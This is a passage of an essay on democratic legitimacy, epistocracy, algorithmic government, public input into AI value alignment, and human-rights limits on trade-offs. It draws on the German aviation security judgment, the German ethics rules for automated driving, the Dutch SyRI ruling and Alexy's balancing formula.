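2. The members need common laws, but their interests conflict and they disagree about what treating each other as equals involves.
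3. Each member has a fundamental interest in having others respect her judgment when they disagree about justice.
4. A society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. Christiano calls this "public equality".
5. Where people disagree about law and policy, they can achieve public equality only by giving everyone an equal say.
6. Democratic decisions therefore have authority, even over members who think them unjust.

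Christiano supports the third step with three more specific interests: correcting for other people's biases, being at home in the world, and being affirmed as an equal. Surgeons who write a triage rule, for example, may overlook its effects on patients' families without meaning harm. A family with no say also has to live in a world that other people have arranged, and learns that those people rank its judgment below their own.

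The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) presents Christiano as claiming that democracy is the only political arrangement that satisfies both equality and publicity. A kind and clever monarch might advance everyone's interests equally, but many of his subjects couldn't tell, because they disagree about what that involves, whereas they can all see whether they have a vote. One might object that a vote is easier to see than real influence, which money and organisation distribute very unevenly. Christiano asks for "robustly democratic" decision-making and admits that existing democracies fall far short of their ideals, so the objection counts more against those democracies than against his theory.

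The same principle limits what a majority may do. Christiano thinks that treating people publicly as equals also requires liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum income. If an assembly knowingly violates the core of these rights, or of democratic rights, it destroys the equality that gave its decisions authority, so nobody has a duty to obey the decision that violates them. He compares democracy's value to the value of pleasure, which people usually think is good in itself, though they may see nothing good in a sadist's pleasure.

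The political theorist Corey Brettschneider objected that a democratic decision should always carry some weight, even when other considerations outweigh it. Christiano replies with the example of an assembly that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. This decision seems to have no claim on anyone, but if an assembly's decisions always had weight, it would be hard to explain how one person's missing votes could outweigh it. He thinks that whether a court should be able to overturn such a decision depends mostly on whether courts reliably spot these violations and leave other laws alone.

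Christiano also worries about persistent minorities. If 60 percent of a town belongs to one group and 40 percent to another, and each group votes as a bloc on everything, the smaller group never gets its way even though everyone has an equal vote. Christiano counts this as a violation of public equality and suggests giving such a group partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. Losing on one issue doesn't make a group a persistent minority, since a group that loses on welfare checks may win on schools. Consultation doesn't always change the outcome. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed the city's welfare model, but the city carried on with it.

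### Brennan's case for the knowledgeable

The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks equal votes may be a mistake. He defends epistocracy, a system in which political power depends in some way on competence. A country could restrict the vote to people who pass a test, or give the educated extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century. In *Judgments of Superiority* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), an extract from his book *Against Democracy*, Brennan argues that most citizens know almost nothing about politics and that the American public makes systematic mistakes about economics, which he considers worse than ignorance.

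Brennan then replies to Christiano, who had argued that people who put their own judgment above their fellow citizens' in effect treat their own interests as superior too. Brennan thinks his plumber knows more about pipes than he does, but not that the plumber is a better person or deserves more from the government. He accepts that people are biased in their own favor, but says political scientists have overwhelmingly found that people vote for what they take to be the national interest. If so, a few thousand competent voters wouldn't vote only for their own benefit.

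Brennan also denies that it would be disrespectful to build such judgments into law. Suppose a customer starts choking in a shop, and a doctor steps forward. A bystander with no medical training protests that he and the doctor are equals and should toss a coin to decide who helps. The bystander is behaving badly and should get over any hurt feelings. Brennan thinks voters are in the same position if their ignorance leads to unjust wars and bad economic policy.

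The example works because everybody in the shop, including the customer, wants the same thing, and a medical degree is good evidence of who can provide it. Brennan's definition of political judgment also includes judging what a government should aim for, which is hard to test with an exam. An economist may well know better than most voters what a tariff will do to prices and jobs. That's a reason to ask her for an estimate, but not to give her more votes on whether cheaper cars are worth the closure of a steel town.

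Still, voters' factual mistakes do damage. Someone who wants to help the poor may vote for a policy that makes them poorer. Waldron's reply to Beitz is weaker here, because people who disagree about justice still mostly agree that poverty and needless wars are bad. If an epistocracy reliably produced less of both, that would be a serious argument for it.

Christiano says that justice must be seen to be done. Brennan replies that people can't see justice being done unless it is being done, so if epistocracy produced more just laws, citizens of a democracy would only think they were seeing justice. This reply assumes that justice depends entirely on which laws are made. Christiano thinks that treating people justly includes giving them an equal say, so a person without a vote can correctly see an injustice even if every law is excellent.

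Estlund's worry about hidden biases among the well educated also applies to any test of competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls this the demographic objection.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that democracy is compatible with rule by the competent. Voters in a representative democracy elect officials who then have considerable freedom in how they govern. If the system is well designed, Landa and Pevnick argue, these officials will be an especially competent subset of citizens, and the demographic objection won't apply to how they gained power. Brennan himself remarks that democrats expect voters to look for the better candidates. How well this works depends largely on how often voters find them, but representation at least lets people defer to someone's competence while keeping their equal vote, and remove that person at the next election.

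### Whether algorithms could serve citizens better

In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, about 30 percent of people in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands could imagine smart machines replacing their politicians. The appeal is that a program has no donors, doesn't have to win elections, and can consider far more data than a minister. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from reflecting the will of the people, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. If only output legitimacy matters, it's not obvious that a government should need voters.

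Somebody has to tell a decision tool what counts as a good output. Nearly everyone would agree on some goals, such as fewer burglaries, though that agreement might weaken once people learned how much surveillance it would take. For other goals, such as the right balance between pensions and schools, there is no agreed answer on which to train a model. People also change their minds about goals. A system built in 1955 to give citizens what they wanted might have learned that married women shouldn't have careers, and nothing in its goal would have led it to start the argument that changed people's views. Citizens who have handed over the choice of goals also need a way to take it back.

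Even where the goal is clear, there may be a problem with how the program reaches it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within the system. He is not worried about machines seizing power. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
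2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's opportunities to do either.

Relying on decision systems that people can't understand threatens legitimacy. Danaher distinguishes this threat from the more familiar worry that companies and governments collect data secretly. A system could use only data that people had willingly given it and still reach its decisions in a way they couldn't follow.

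Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. A traditional warehouse stores similar items together, so workers can find them on their own. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software puts each item wherever there is space. This wastes less room, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions, even though they know why the system exists and roughly how it works. Danaher thinks public decisions could gradually come to depend on software in the same way.

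Danaher argues that a taxpayer audited because of an algorithm needs to know more than that it picks out likely tax evaders. She doesn't need every detail, but the state is using force against her, and treating her as an equal means letting her examine and criticise the factors that led to her audit. He doesn't expect designers to solve the problem by building simpler systems. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many algorithms, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program interacts with many others. If a few experts did understand the whole, citizens would be subject to those experts, which would again be epistocracy.

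Danaher nonetheless argues against simply resisting these systems, because tax agencies are short of staff and an algorithm that finds evaders raises money for schools and hospitals. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation can protect minorities from officials' hidden biases, but notes that programmers may build the same biases into the code. Danaher considers ways of keeping people involved, from human review to merging humans with machines. He doubts that any would be enough alone, though a combination might be.

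His first premise may be too demanding. Few people understand the whole tax code or a central bank's forecasts, and few think this makes all taxes illegitimate. A more realistic requirement is that somebody independent, such as an opposition politician, a journalist or a tribunal, can understand the system well enough to challenge it on other people's behalf. Understanding isn't enough, though. Robodebt's formula was simple enough to explain in a sentence, and the department kept using it for years.

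Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opaque government is wrong because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public, and that opacity itself does not make a decision illegitimate. A minister who hides her reasons, for example, fails the people she owes an explanation. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy don't apply to them with the same force and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

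This is a good objection to Danaher's argument as it stands, but it matters less while people are still in charge. A ministry that sends out fines owes the recipients an explanation, whether a clerk or a program worked out the fines. If nobody at the ministry can give one, the ministry has failed in its duty, and it can't transfer that duty to software. Volkov's puzzle would matter more for a government with no officials behind the algorithm.

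### The justificatory gap in AI alignment

Governments choose values for other people, and so do AI companies when they decide what their models will refuse to do. Steingrüber and Baum divide the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical part, which is getting a system to follow certain norms, and a normative part, which is deciding on the norms. Either experts or the people affected could make that decision.

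Being certain which norms are right would justify imposing them, but nobody is certain, partly because thoughtful people disagree and partly because it's unclear whether moral questions have a single correct answer or how one would find it. An assistant also has to weigh morality against law and manners. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally harmless but illegal, and people disagree about whether morality or law should count for more. Steingrüber and Baum say that this uncertainty leaves a "justificatory gap". Supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill it with the political justification that everyone affected had a say in the norms.

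People who want the public to help choose an AI system's values give two kinds of reasons. Instrumental reasons are about results, for example that the system will serve people better if they help choose its values. Non-instrumental reasons would apply even if the results were no better, for example that it's wrong for a few people to impose their values on everyone else.

Politics provides some evidence for the instrumental case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. It also quotes the economist Amartya Sen's claim that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The philosopher John Dewey thought that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where it lies. These points support giving people some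 way to complain and to punish those who ignore them. They are weaker support for letting people write a chatbot's rules, because its makers might learn as much from a good system for handling complaints.

Supporters could also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which requires voters to judge independently and be right more often than not. But voting in secret doesn't make people independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared language, make people right or wrong together. Suppose that on four questions in five the available evidence is good and each voter has a 70 percent chance of being right, while on the fifth it is misleading and each has a 20 percent chance. The average voter is right 60 percent of the time. A huge electorate will be right on nearly all the questions with good evidence and almost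 none of the others, so it will be right about 80 percent of the time. That's better than one voter, but adding more voters won't raise the rate further.

Theorists can restore independence by considering the two sorts of question separately, but then the voters are no longer competent on both. On moral questions, the common cause might be an upbringing that nearly everyone shares. Steingrüber and Baum also point out a tension between the theorem's requirement of a correct answer and the uncertainty that made people turn to democracy.

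They think the non-instrumental case should rest on coercion, of the kind a shopper would face if the only practical way to buy food were an assistant that refused to buy meat. Supporters of democratic alignment would have to establish four things:

1. A company can coerce people through the norms it builds into an AI system.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
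4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

None of these claims is easy to establish. Coercion depends on users having no practical alternative, so a government might do more good by preventing monopolies than by organising votes. Experts could support that policy too, which makes the fourth claim doubtful. The second claim assumes that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it, which is itself a moral claim. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people could be more certain of this than of most moral claims, and that seems right. Someone unsure whether an assistant should help with hunting can still be quite sure that strangers shouldn't force their answer on her.

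The third claim faces a problem like the one Estlund found in Waldron. Any democratic process has rules, such as equal votes, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. A vote on the rules would need rules of its own. Christiano's best answer would be that public equality is a minimal standard that people can share while disagreeing about almost everything else. That answer might satisfy most citizens of a liberal democracy but would be less persuasive to someone who thinks religious scholars should decide moral questions.

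A democratic process can also coerce the people it outvotes. Suppose 70 percent of users vote that the only widely available assistant must refuse to help with hunting. The hunters had an equal say, but they still can't get help. The designers could avoid this by including only norms that everybody accepts, but Steingrüber and Baum expect that to leave too little to regulate an AI system effectively. Adding norms that some people reject brings back the risk of coercion. Steingrüber and Baum favor a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, at least for some uses, along with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all have the same values.

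### Consultation, votes and laws

Developers already use a lot of human judgment to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles and trains the model to follow them. Schuster and Kilov have criticised such methods as undemocratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that developers use these methods to build norms into a model, not to choose the norms. A company could take its list of principles from a philosopher, a parliament or its own lawyers, and the training would work the same way.

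In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for principles for an AI model, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Written principles suit public input well because people can read and criticise them more easily than thousands of separate ratings. But public input doesn't by itself transfer the decision to the public. Somebody still has to choose whom to ask, combine overlapping or contradictory suggestions into a usable list, and decide whether customers will ever use a model trained on it. If the company does all three, it has much the same authority over the model as before, though it is probably better informed.

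A more recent project, described in *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), starts with the law instead of the model. Its website helps people find bills and policies on AI, question them with a chatbot, and draft changes. The site's library has 3,653 document versions from city, state and national governments. The researchers gave two AI bills to 24 people who knew little about them, including six in a pilot. When asked what they would change, participants mostly wanted to know how the bills would work in practice, including what they covered, how long companies would keep data and who would enforce the rules.

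Those are useful questions for a legislator, and people without legal training came up with them. But the participants seldom opened the passages that the chatbot cited, so they were partly relying on its account of the law. The study also didn't include the tools for redrafting a bill and publishing the result. Legislatures don't have to read what users publish, and publishing it doesn't change any model.

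Most public-input exercises are consultations of this kind. Gaikwad and colleagues mention earlier ones, including Regulation Room, which helped non-experts comment on proposed US federal rules, and a Finnish project that gathered the public's ideas for a law on off-road traffic. A consultation differs from a binding vote and from legislation mainly in who has the final say:

| Form | Who takes part | Who has the final say | Whom the result binds |
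|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | People who volunteer or whom the organiser invites | The organiser | Nobody, until the organiser adopts it |
| Binding vote | Everyone whom the rules count as a member | The voters, on the question in front of them | The members, and a company only if it has committed itself |
| Legislation | Voters, through representatives they can remove | The legislature, within the constitution | Everyone in the jurisdiction |

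A binding vote may not be the best way to govern an AI model, even if it sounds the most democratic. Whoever writes the question has a lot of control over the answer, and a yes-or-no vote leaves no room for compromise. Voters can also demand incompatible things, such as a model that answers every medical question and never gives medical advice. Legislators can bargain, hear evidence and amend a bill. Christiano thinks the need to win over people with different views also tends to filter out the worst proposals. Legislation is much slower, though, so a legislature could reasonably set broad limits and leave companies to consult the public about the details.

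The White House Accord of September 2026 fits none of the three rows. It is a voluntary agreement between the US president and the heads of AI companies, and no legislature voted on it. In its favor, voters elected the president, the companies consented, and a voluntary promise is quicker to make than a statute. But a president speaks for the side that won, whereas in a legislature, representatives of the people who voted against him could have proposed amendments and made supporters defend the terms in public. Voters also can't hold the executives to account at an election, and a company can abandon its promise without breaking the law. By Christiano's standard, the public has little reason to regard the accord as a decision it made as equals, even if the terms are good.

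### Who belongs to the public

All of these methods require someone to decide who may take part. Philosophers call this the boundary problem, and a vote can't solve it, because the organisers would first have to decide who could vote. Countries mostly avoid the question by using the borders they already have, but people in many countries use the same AI model, so those borders don't settle who should have a say over it.

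Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in one country and 5 million in another. If each user has one vote, the smaller country's users could be outvoted on every question that divides the two. If each country has one vote, a user in the smaller country has 20 times the influence of one in the larger. Counting only users also excludes people who are affected by the model without choosing to be, such as a job applicant whose CV it ranks.

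Christiano thinks equal votes are clearly appropriate in what he calls a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's, so people have roughly equal stakes in how things go. Many modern states come close to this, because their citizens depend on the same courts, schools and public services. A chatbot's users generally don't share a common world. One may rely on it for medical advice while another uses it to write birthday poems, so it's not clear that they should have equal votes on how it discusses medicine.

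People outside the company's home country may still have a claim to be heard. Christiano, writing about states, says that Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans ought to have some say in what happens in the United States. For now, he thinks they should have it through negotiations between governments, provided that the governments represent their people and don't take unfair advantage of each other. Countries can also regulate how companies use AI within their own borders, as the European Union does. But Gaikwad and colleagues report that binding AI legislation is concentrated in the United States, and that most other countries have so far published only national strategies.

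Negotiation between governments works badly for people whose government doesn't represent them. A dictator might ask an AI company to make its model refuse questions about his opponents and call this respect for national values. If the company consults his citizens directly, this may be the only say they get, but they would have no way to make the company act on their views.

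## Human rights as limits on what may be traded

People have human rights whether or not they have a vote, and whether or not their neighbors would vote to respect those rights. A prisoner in a dictatorship has a right not to be tortured, and so does a prisoner whom 90 percent of voters in a democracy want tortured. Such a right rules out a way of treating a person, however much others would gain from it.

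Cost-benefit analysis has trouble representing a right as a limit on what may be traded, because whatever weight an official gives one person's loss, enough small gains to others will outweigh it. Suppose an official in a town of 10,000 taxpayers calculates that prosecuting one innocent claimant, Maria, with plenty of publicity would deter enough benefit fraud to save each taxpayer €10, or €100,000 in all. Maria would lose her job and her flat, which the official values at €60,000, so the plan has a net benefit of €40,000. If the official counts harm to an innocent person double, Maria's loss becomes €120,000 and the plan fails. But in a town of 20,000 taxpayers, the plan would save €200,000 and pass again.

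An economist could object that the truth would leak and destroy trust in the courts, which would cost far more than €100,000. That may well be right, but it makes Maria's safety depend on the chance of a leak. If she has a right not to be framed, that right doesn't depend on how many taxpayers there are or how well the official keeps secrets.

Giving a right infinite weight doesn't help when the same right is at stake on both sides. If the police could save two people from torture only by torturing one innocent person, both sides of the sum would be infinite. The state must try to protect everyone from torture, but human rights law clearly forbids it to torture anyone to do so, because the right not to be tortured limits what the state itself may do.

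Few rights in the European Convention on Human Rights are absolute. One is the right not to be tortured, which has no exceptions, even in wartime. The right to respect for private life is qualified, meaning that the state may limit it under stated conditions. For example, police can search a house if a law allows it and they have a good enough reason.

### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. He made the call and landed. With this and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, Germany's parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Six people challenged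 the law, and those whose case the court heard argued that they flew often and might be on a plane that was shot down.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the judges declared the law void. Germany's constitution treats the right to life as qualified, so parliament can limit it by statute, but it treats human dignity as inviolable. The judges held that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their dignity, because the state would treat them as mere objects, "killed as a means to save others". They rejected five arguments for the law:

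- Passengers accept the risk of being shot down when they board. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers are going to die anyway. The judges replied that a life has the same protection however little of it is left, and that nobody on the ground can usually be sure the passengers are doomed.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. This, the judges said, denies that they are human beings.
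- Citizens must sacrifice themselves if that is the only way to save the state. The judges left open whether such a duty exists, because the law dealt with attacks on people and not with attempts to destroy the state.
- The state has to protect the people on the ground. The judges agreed, but held that it may use only means that the constitution allows.

The judges took a different view of an aircraft with only attackers on board. Saving lives was an important enough aim to justify shooting it down, doing so might achieve that aim, and no milder method was sure to work as well. The attackers could also save themselves at any moment by giving up. The judges were therefore willing to weigh the attackers' lives against other people's, but not the passengers' lives. They still struck down this part of the law, because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such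 an emergency.

The best objection to refusing to count lives is that more people die as a result. Suppose a plane carrying 100 passengers is heading for a tower with 3,000 people in it. If the air force shoots the plane down, the passengers die. If it doesn't, they die a few minutes later, along with the 3,000 people in the tower.

The judges relied partly on uncertainty. A pilots' association told them that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening on board, and that a hijacker's aims usually remain a guess until the end. But uncertainty alone can't support a complete ban, only a cautious law on when to shoot. A needless shooting would kill 100 people, and failing to shoot when the threat is real would kill 3,000 more people than shooting would. By the cut-off formula, a minister who wanted the fewest expected deaths would shoot if the chance of an attack was above 100/3,100, or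 about 3 percent. If only 50 people were in the target area, the cut-off would be 100/150, or 67 percent.

The ban therefore depends on the argument about dignity, which has a weak point. A surgeon who kills one patient to give his organs to five others needs that patient's body. The air force's plan, by contrast, would work just as well if the plane were empty, so it isn't obvious that the passengers die as a means to anything. The judges' broader complaint that the state would decide whether innocent people live, and give them no say in it, still stands. Someone who accepts that complaint must also accept that, in some cases, the state will not save thousands of people it could have saved.

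### Rules for self-driving cars

A similar problem arises when a self-driving car can't avoid hitting somebody. The German government asked the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) for rules. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a bishop, and its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving decided that cars must put human life before property and animals. The cars may not choose between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, regardless of the preferences of visitors to the Moral Machine website. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but it said that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules,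 according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

It is hard to see how a car can reduce the number of victims without offsetting them against one another. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the Commission, told Just Auto that a hijacked plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas a car's programmers don't know who the victims will be. The Commission compared programming cars to reduce the number of victims to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk in advance.

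If a car must hit either one pedestrian or a group of three and chooses at random, each of the four has a one-in-two chance of being hit. If it always hits the smaller number, a person who is equally likely to be any of the four has only a one-in-four chance, so she has a good reason to accept this rule before she knows where she will be standing. But the rule is worse for a man who always walks alone, because it raises his chance from one in two to certainty. The Commission said that programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally, and a rule that considers only the number of people hit may fail that condition.

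Lütge's distinction also seems too weak to separate the two cases. When parliament passed the aviation law, it didn't know who the passengers would be either, and most Germans could have been in the plane or in the tower. If not knowing the victims justifies the programming, it seems to justify the law too. It makes little difference to the person who dies that a minister would be deciding about a particular plane, while a car follows a rule somebody wrote years earlier.

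The Commission refused to conclude that one person may be sacrificed to save several, but thought a different answer might be right if several people were already in immediate danger. Its members couldn't agree on this and asked for more research. They also acknowledged that their simpler rules had limits. For example, hitting a road tanker to avoid a pedestrian damages only property at first, but the oil may hurt people later. The Commission kept the rule of preferring property damage to injury because it was technically feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

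### Proportionality and the SyRI judgment

Disputes about decision tools more often involve qualified rights. Courts in Europe usually apply a proportionality test to limits on these rights. A limit passes if it has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and not excessive. It must also have a basis in law.

One of the best-known rulings of this kind is The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let Dutch public bodies link their records to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the system couldn't use. SyRI gave points for each sign of risk, with more points for rarer signs. If the total passed a cut-off and the case survived a further check, the minister could issue a risk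 report marking the person as worth investigating. Authorities could keep the report for two years without telling the person. Several civil society groups sued, joined by a trade union federation.

Naarttijärvi (2019), in *Legality and Democratic Deliberation in Black Box Policing*, explains that European human rights law requires more than a statute as the legal basis for restricting a right. People must be able to find the law and foresee its effects, and it must limit officials' discretion. A clear statute can still fail this requirement when software is used to apply it, because its effects then also depend on code that neither citizens nor legislators understand. The court in the SyRI case didn't decide whether the law was clear enough, because the law failed on other grounds.

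Both sides accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court also found a pressing need to act, noting that the claimants hadn't disputed the State's estimate of €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud.

On suitability, the claimants said that SyRI projects had produced no results. The court answered that the State did not have to prove in advance that the system worked. This is probably the weakest part of the judgment. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, examined SyRI and two English police tools and complained that nobody had systematically evaluated whether any of them achieved its purpose. Strictly requiring proof would prevent even a trial, but SyRI and its forerunners had been running for years, and no intrusion is justified if the system catches nobody.

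A limit on a right is necessary only if no less intrusive measure would work as well. The claimants suggested checking applications more strictly at the start, so that fewer people would need investigating later. The court held that they hadn't shown this would achieve enough of what SyRI did. It was more troubled by how the authorities approved each project. Every agency judged whether its own files were needed, but no independent body considered what all the files would reveal together. The advisory steering group consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

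The law failed mainly at this last step, balance. The State refused to disclose the signs of risk or the model, because people might change their behavior to avoid detection. It said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, while the claimants suspected deep learning. The court assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but said it could not verify the State's description.

This secrecy was decisive because, without knowing how SyRI selected people, the court could only take the State's word that its benefits justified the intrusion into their lives. People named in a risk report couldn't defend themselves against it, and people who weren't named couldn't find out whether the State had used their data properly. Outsiders couldn't check for discrimination either, which was a real risk because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Staff did look for false positives,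 but their method for making the final selection was also secret.

The State's concern about fraudsters was reasonable, and the court didn't require it to publish everything. The court held that other legal safeguards might compensate for secrecy, so an independent body could perhaps inspect a model in confidence. The court also didn't ban risk profiling, so the government could have tried again with a more open system, such as the kind of model Amsterdam chose for Smart Check.

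The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how the same protections can fail. Tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead to a demand for a whole year's allowance. The authorities also discriminated on the basis of nationality. Parents went to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court held that the law left no room to reduce the demands, so parents could lose even after showing that a demand was grossly excessive. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

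### Whether rights reasoning is a calculation

The last step of proportionality looks rather like cost-benefit analysis. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, even gives it a formula. To compare a right with a competing principle, one calculates

Weight = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

where the terms in the top line concern the right, and those in the bottom line concern the competing principle:

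- I₁ is how seriously the measure would interfere with the right, and I₂ is how seriously the competing principle would suffer without the measure. A light interference counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4.
- A is how important each principle is in the abstract. If the two are equally important, these terms cancel out.
- R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. It is 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false.

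The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the competing principle if it is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the legislature may choose. Alexy's standard example of a light interference is requiring tobacco companies to print health warnings, whereas a total ban on tobacco would be a serious one.

The Hague court didn't use this formula, but SyRI can illustrate it. Suppose a judge considers the intrusion into private life moderate and certain, the harm from unchecked fraud serious, and the two principles equally important in the abstract. The result then depends on how good the evidence is that SyRI would prevent the fraud:

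| Claim that SyRI would prevent the fraud | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | (2 × 1) / (4 × 1) = 0.5 | SyRI may go ahead |
| Plausible | (2 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 1 | The legislature may choose |
| Not evidently false | (2 × 1) / (4 × ¼) = 2 | Privacy prevails |

This is another reason a state can lose a case by keeping its system secret. It can hardly persuade a judge that the system is reliable if it won't show how the system works.

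But the numbers come from moral judgments, and changing them slightly can change the result. If a serious interference counted as 3 instead of 4, the tie in the second row would become 2 / (3 × ½) = 1.33, and privacy would win. Alexy prefers a scale that doubles because he thinks rights should become disproportionately harder to override as the interference gets worse, which is a good reason but also a moral judgment.

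Maria's case shows a bigger gap, which is that the formula doesn't specify whether to weigh each taxpayer's loss or the total. If a judge looks at what each taxpayer stands to lose, €10 is a light loss and Maria's is serious, so her right wins by 4 to 1 in a town of any size. If the judge looks at the total, €200,000 might count as serious too, and the result would be a tie. Whether the formula protects Maria from being outnumbered therefore depends on which loss the judge chooses to weigh before using it.

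In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy answers two objections to balancing that he attributes to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The first is that balancing is irrational and endangers rights by depriving them of their special force. The second is that it takes judges out of the realm of right and wrong, so they can no longer justify a decision as correct. Alexy replies that balancing has a rational structure. The worse the interference with one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other, and judges can give reasons for how they rate each. For example, most people would agree that a health warning interferes less with a company's freedom than a ban does. This answers the charge that balancing is arbitrary, but it helps less when people disagree about the ratings.

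In *Proportionality*, Tsakyrakis (2008) calls the test a misguided quest for precision and objectivity, and thinks courts should consider the moral issues directly. His criticism fits Maria's case well, because comparing her loss with the taxpayers' gain seems to miss that the town would wrong her by knowingly punishing her for something she didn't do. In a later article, *Total Freedom*, he suggests that judges like proportionality because it eases their worries about their legitimacy.

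The test has defenders. *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review* summarises its author's direct response to Tsakyrakis. Proportionality arguably organises moral reasoning instead of replacing it. In the SyRI case, the judges assigned no numbers, and the steps of the test led them to a plainly moral issue, that the state was drawing conclusions about people who could neither discover nor challenge those conclusions. Tsakyrakis could answer that the judges might as well have started with that issue, but the earlier steps were useful because they required the state to explain what the system was for.

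According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, the legal scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde argued that proportionality deprives democratic lawmaking of its central role, because a judge who can weigh everything can overrule almost any statute. Alexy's rule for ties partly addresses this objection by leaving close cases to the legislature. The Hague court similarly gave the State some latitude in deciding whether the country needed a system like SyRI.

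### Assessing rights in advance

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, so lawmakers have begun to require organisations to consider rights before they use a tool. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to a regulator. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027.

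Article 27 would only partly have met the Dutch court's concerns. An agency planning a system like SyRI would have to think about the people it might harm, but it would still be assessing itself. It would have to notify the regulator but wouldn't need the regulator's approval, and the court had objected to the lack of independent review beforehand.

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has also written a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. Countries that join must identify and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights and give people effective remedies. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each country choose how to deal with other companies.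 It excludes national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to national security.

It's unclear how often assessments change decisions. The Dutch government had assessed the SyRI law's effects on data protection, but a court still found that the law violated human rights. The government did not assess individual projects separately, although the court knew of only five. In Amsterdam, tests and objections led the city to change its welfare model, but officials stopped the project only after a disappointing pilot. These cases suggest that assessments change a tool's details more easily than they prevent its use. But courts and newspapers won't hear about ideas that agencies drop early because of an assessment, so the known cases may make assessments look less effective than they are.

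Assessments probably matter more when a bad result has consequences. Yeung and Harkens argue that developers of criminal justice tools should work with legal experts throughout, and that authorities shouldn't use a tool unless they can demonstrate that it respects the law and human rights. Under that rule, an agency with only vague answers would have to wait, whereas now it can often record them and proceed.

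### Vagueness, culture and enforcement

A programmer may reasonably be unsure how to implement a requirement to respect human dignity. Court decisions make such requirements more precise. After the SyRI judgment, a Dutch agency knows that it can't keep its risk model secret without strong safeguards, and the aviation judgment leaves little doubt that the German state may not shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent passengers aboard. But each judgment settles only part of the problem. Members of the Ethics Commission, for example, knew the aviation judgment well and still couldn't agree about self-driving cars.

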